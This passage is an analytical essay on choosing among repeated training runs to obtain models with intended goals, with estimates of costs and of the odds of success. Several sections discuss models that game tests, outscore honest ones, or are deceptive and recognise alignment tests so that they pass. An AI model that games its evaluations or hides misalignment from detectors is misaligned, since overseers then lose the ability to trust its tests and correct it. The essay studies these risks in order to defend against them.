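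Later training reduces the gain further, to a_N√ρ rσ, where r is the correlation between the trait before and after that training and σ is now the trait's standard deviation afterward. With ten runs, a reliability of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.5, the gain would be only 0.38 standard deviations. Some early differences persist through fine-tuning, as they did in Yang and Park's city models, but a developer can avoid relying on this by testing models after the final stage.

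#### Changing the objective instead

Selecting among runs is most useful when it can achieve about as much as a new objective would. Suppose a new reward would shift average caution by two standard deviations. To match that by selection, developers would need about 27 runs if their test of caution were perfect, but about 18,000 if its reliability were 0.25.

A similar comparison applies when a goal is either present or absent. Jiang and colleagues' penalty reduced the number of runs that gamed their tests from seven in ten to two in ten. If those rates are accurate, one run with the penalty has an 80% chance of avoiding the problem. A developer who kept the original reward would need five runs to have at least that chance of getting a good one, plus a test to identify it. Developers can also combine the two approaches, since two runs with the penalty would give a 96% chance of at least one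 good run.

### Goals that few runs learn

The bell curve is a poor description when runs divide into distinct groups. If a share p of runs learns the wanted goal, the probability that at least one of N independent runs learns it is

$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

To have a 95% chance of getting a given preference at least once, developers would need 9 training runs if 30% of runs produce it, 29 if 10% do and 299 if 1% do. For a preference that appears in one run in 512, as it did among the maze agents, they would need 1,533. The true rate of that preference is very uncertain, so the number could be anywhere from about 270 to 60,000.

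Finding a rare goal also requires a test with very few false positives. Among 1,533 runs, about three would have the wanted goal. A test that wrongly accepted 1% of the rest would also pass about 15 runs without it. A second test with the same error rate would remove nearly all of those, but only if it did not make the same mistakes as the first.

The cost of such a search depends on the model. The table uses the training costs reported for four kinds of model and assumes that each run costs the same.

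| Model | One run | 1,533 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lending models of Hays and colleagues | $0.00004 | 6 cents |
| Maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek | 40 minutes | 43 days |
| Healthcare model of Sumit and colleagues | 35 to 50 minutes on one GPU | 37 to 53 days |
| BERT pretraining by Sellam and colleagues | 4.5 days on 16 chips | 19 years |

If one training run of a large language model cost $100 million, ten runs would cost $1 billion and 1,533 would cost about $153 billion. A developer whose largest run already uses most of the available computing power could not train even two such models without making each one smaller or taking longer. Developers of the largest models therefore cannot choose among full training runs, except perhaps among a very few.

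#### Repeating only part of the training

Developers can reduce the cost by pretraining once and repeating only the later stages. If fine-tuning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a hundred fine-tuned versions cost about as much as one more pretraining run. But all of these versions share whatever the pretraining seed determined.

Chang and colleagues estimated that, in small safety-trained models, the pretraining run accounted for 32% of the variance in refusal rates and the post-training seed for 19%. Repeating only post-training would therefore preserve roughly 61% of the standard deviation due to chance (√(0.19/0.51)). These estimates are uncertain and cover only one trait, but choosing the best of a hundred versions with 61% of the spread would still gain about as much as choosing the best of ten complete runs.

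An early test that takes little compute would also help. Before any fine-tuning, Yang and Park used a simple linear model to look for useful geometry in the internal numbers of their 278 pretrained models. The top-ranked tenth included 7 of the 15 models that later generalised best, whereas random selection would have found one or two. A developer who fine-tuned only this tenth would save most of the compute needed for fine-tuning, but would miss more than half of the best models.

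### Passing the test and having the goal

Selection finds models that pass a test, and some of those may have the wrong goal. Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should change a developer's mind. If G means that a model has the wanted goal, then

$$\frac{P(G\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{not }G\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid G)}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not }G)} .$$

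In a scenario from *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, 90% of a developer's ideas for training produce misaligned models, and aligned models usually pass the available test. If 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass, half of the models that pass are aligned. Choosing a model that passes would therefore raise the chance of getting an aligned one from 10% to 50%.

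The post contrasts this with training a model to pass the test. Someone who asks passers-by to say a phrase in French until one of them can has probably found a French speaker. If they instead offer a million pounds for the phrase, people who don't speak French will look it up. Training against a test similarly pushes a model towards other ways of passing, while rejecting a model and starting a new run does not.

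This advantage is small if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* acknowledges that if only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. If deceptive models recognise the test and all pass, as Hubinger fears, passing provides no evidence of alignment.

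A high pass rate can mean little by itself. *Calibrating alignment evals* notes that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test has a sensitivity of 60% than if it has one of 99%. Suppose sensitivity is the share of bad models that a test catches, half of all models are bad, and every good model passes. Then 71% of the models that pass are good if the test's sensitivity is 60%, compared with 99% of them if its sensitivity is 99%.

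#### When more runs make the choice worse

Choosing the highest scorer can be riskier than accepting the first model that passes. Suppose 1% of runs produce a model that games the test and outscores every honest one. A developer who picks the highest scorer from 100 runs then has a 63% chance of choosing such a model, compared with 1% for a single run.

If the pass mark is fixed, the share of good models among those that pass stays the same however many runs the developer needs. That share can fall if the developer keeps changing the training method or the test in response to failures, because each change can favour models with flaws the test misses.

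Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of both training and selection. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that the choice of which measures to leave out of training affects both how well a developer can measure alignment and how much retraining costs. The same reasoning applies to selection, because a score used to pick a model is biased upwards for that model. Black, Koepke and colleagues recommend using fresh data to check whether an apparent reduction in discrimination is real. Testing on fresh questions corrects for luck, but it does not expose a model that games every test of the same kind.

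Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that developers who can detect misalignment could study ways to prevent it by repeatedly checking models against their detectors. It adds that more robust detectors would make this more useful.

Examining the models' internal features might provide such a detector, but these features can also vary between runs. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites an experiment with 146 features that passed a strict test of statistical significance. The strongest feature ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds. A developer who links a feature to an unwanted goal in one model would need to check that link again in the next.

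Selection also leaves untested traits to chance. According to *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), adding more selection criteria does not eliminate multiplicity in deep networks. A developer who picks an agent because it seeks lines has not chosen how it treats obstacles, other agents or objects that never appeared in the tests.

### Averaging models instead of choosing one

Developers can also combine several models, for example by taking a vote among their predictions. Combining models reduces the differences between runs that selection depends on. Jordan trained classifiers without data augmentation that were 87.5% accurate individually, and a large group of them reached 91.2% together. Another set had the same individual accuracy but varied much less between runs, and its group reached only 89.8%. Varied models gain more from being combined because their mistakes are more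 likely to cancel.

Voting on a goal selects the most common preference, even if the developer intended another. Suppose the developer wants lines, and each of nine independent agents always seeks either lines or gems.

| Share of runs that seek lines | Majority vote seeks lines | At least one agent seeks lines |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | Over 99% |
| 70% | 90% | Over 99% |

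If most runs learn the intended goal, voting protects against the ones that don't, and developers don't need to test any agent's goal. If most runs learn another goal, voting makes the wrong result more likely than using a single agent would. Developers could still select a line seeker in that case, but only with a test that can identify one.

Voting also requires running every model each time the system acts. Averaging the models' weights would produce a single model, but Frankle and colleagues found that this usually fails unless the networks shared the early part of training. By the end of that shared training, some of the differences a developer might want to average away, or choose between, may already be settled.
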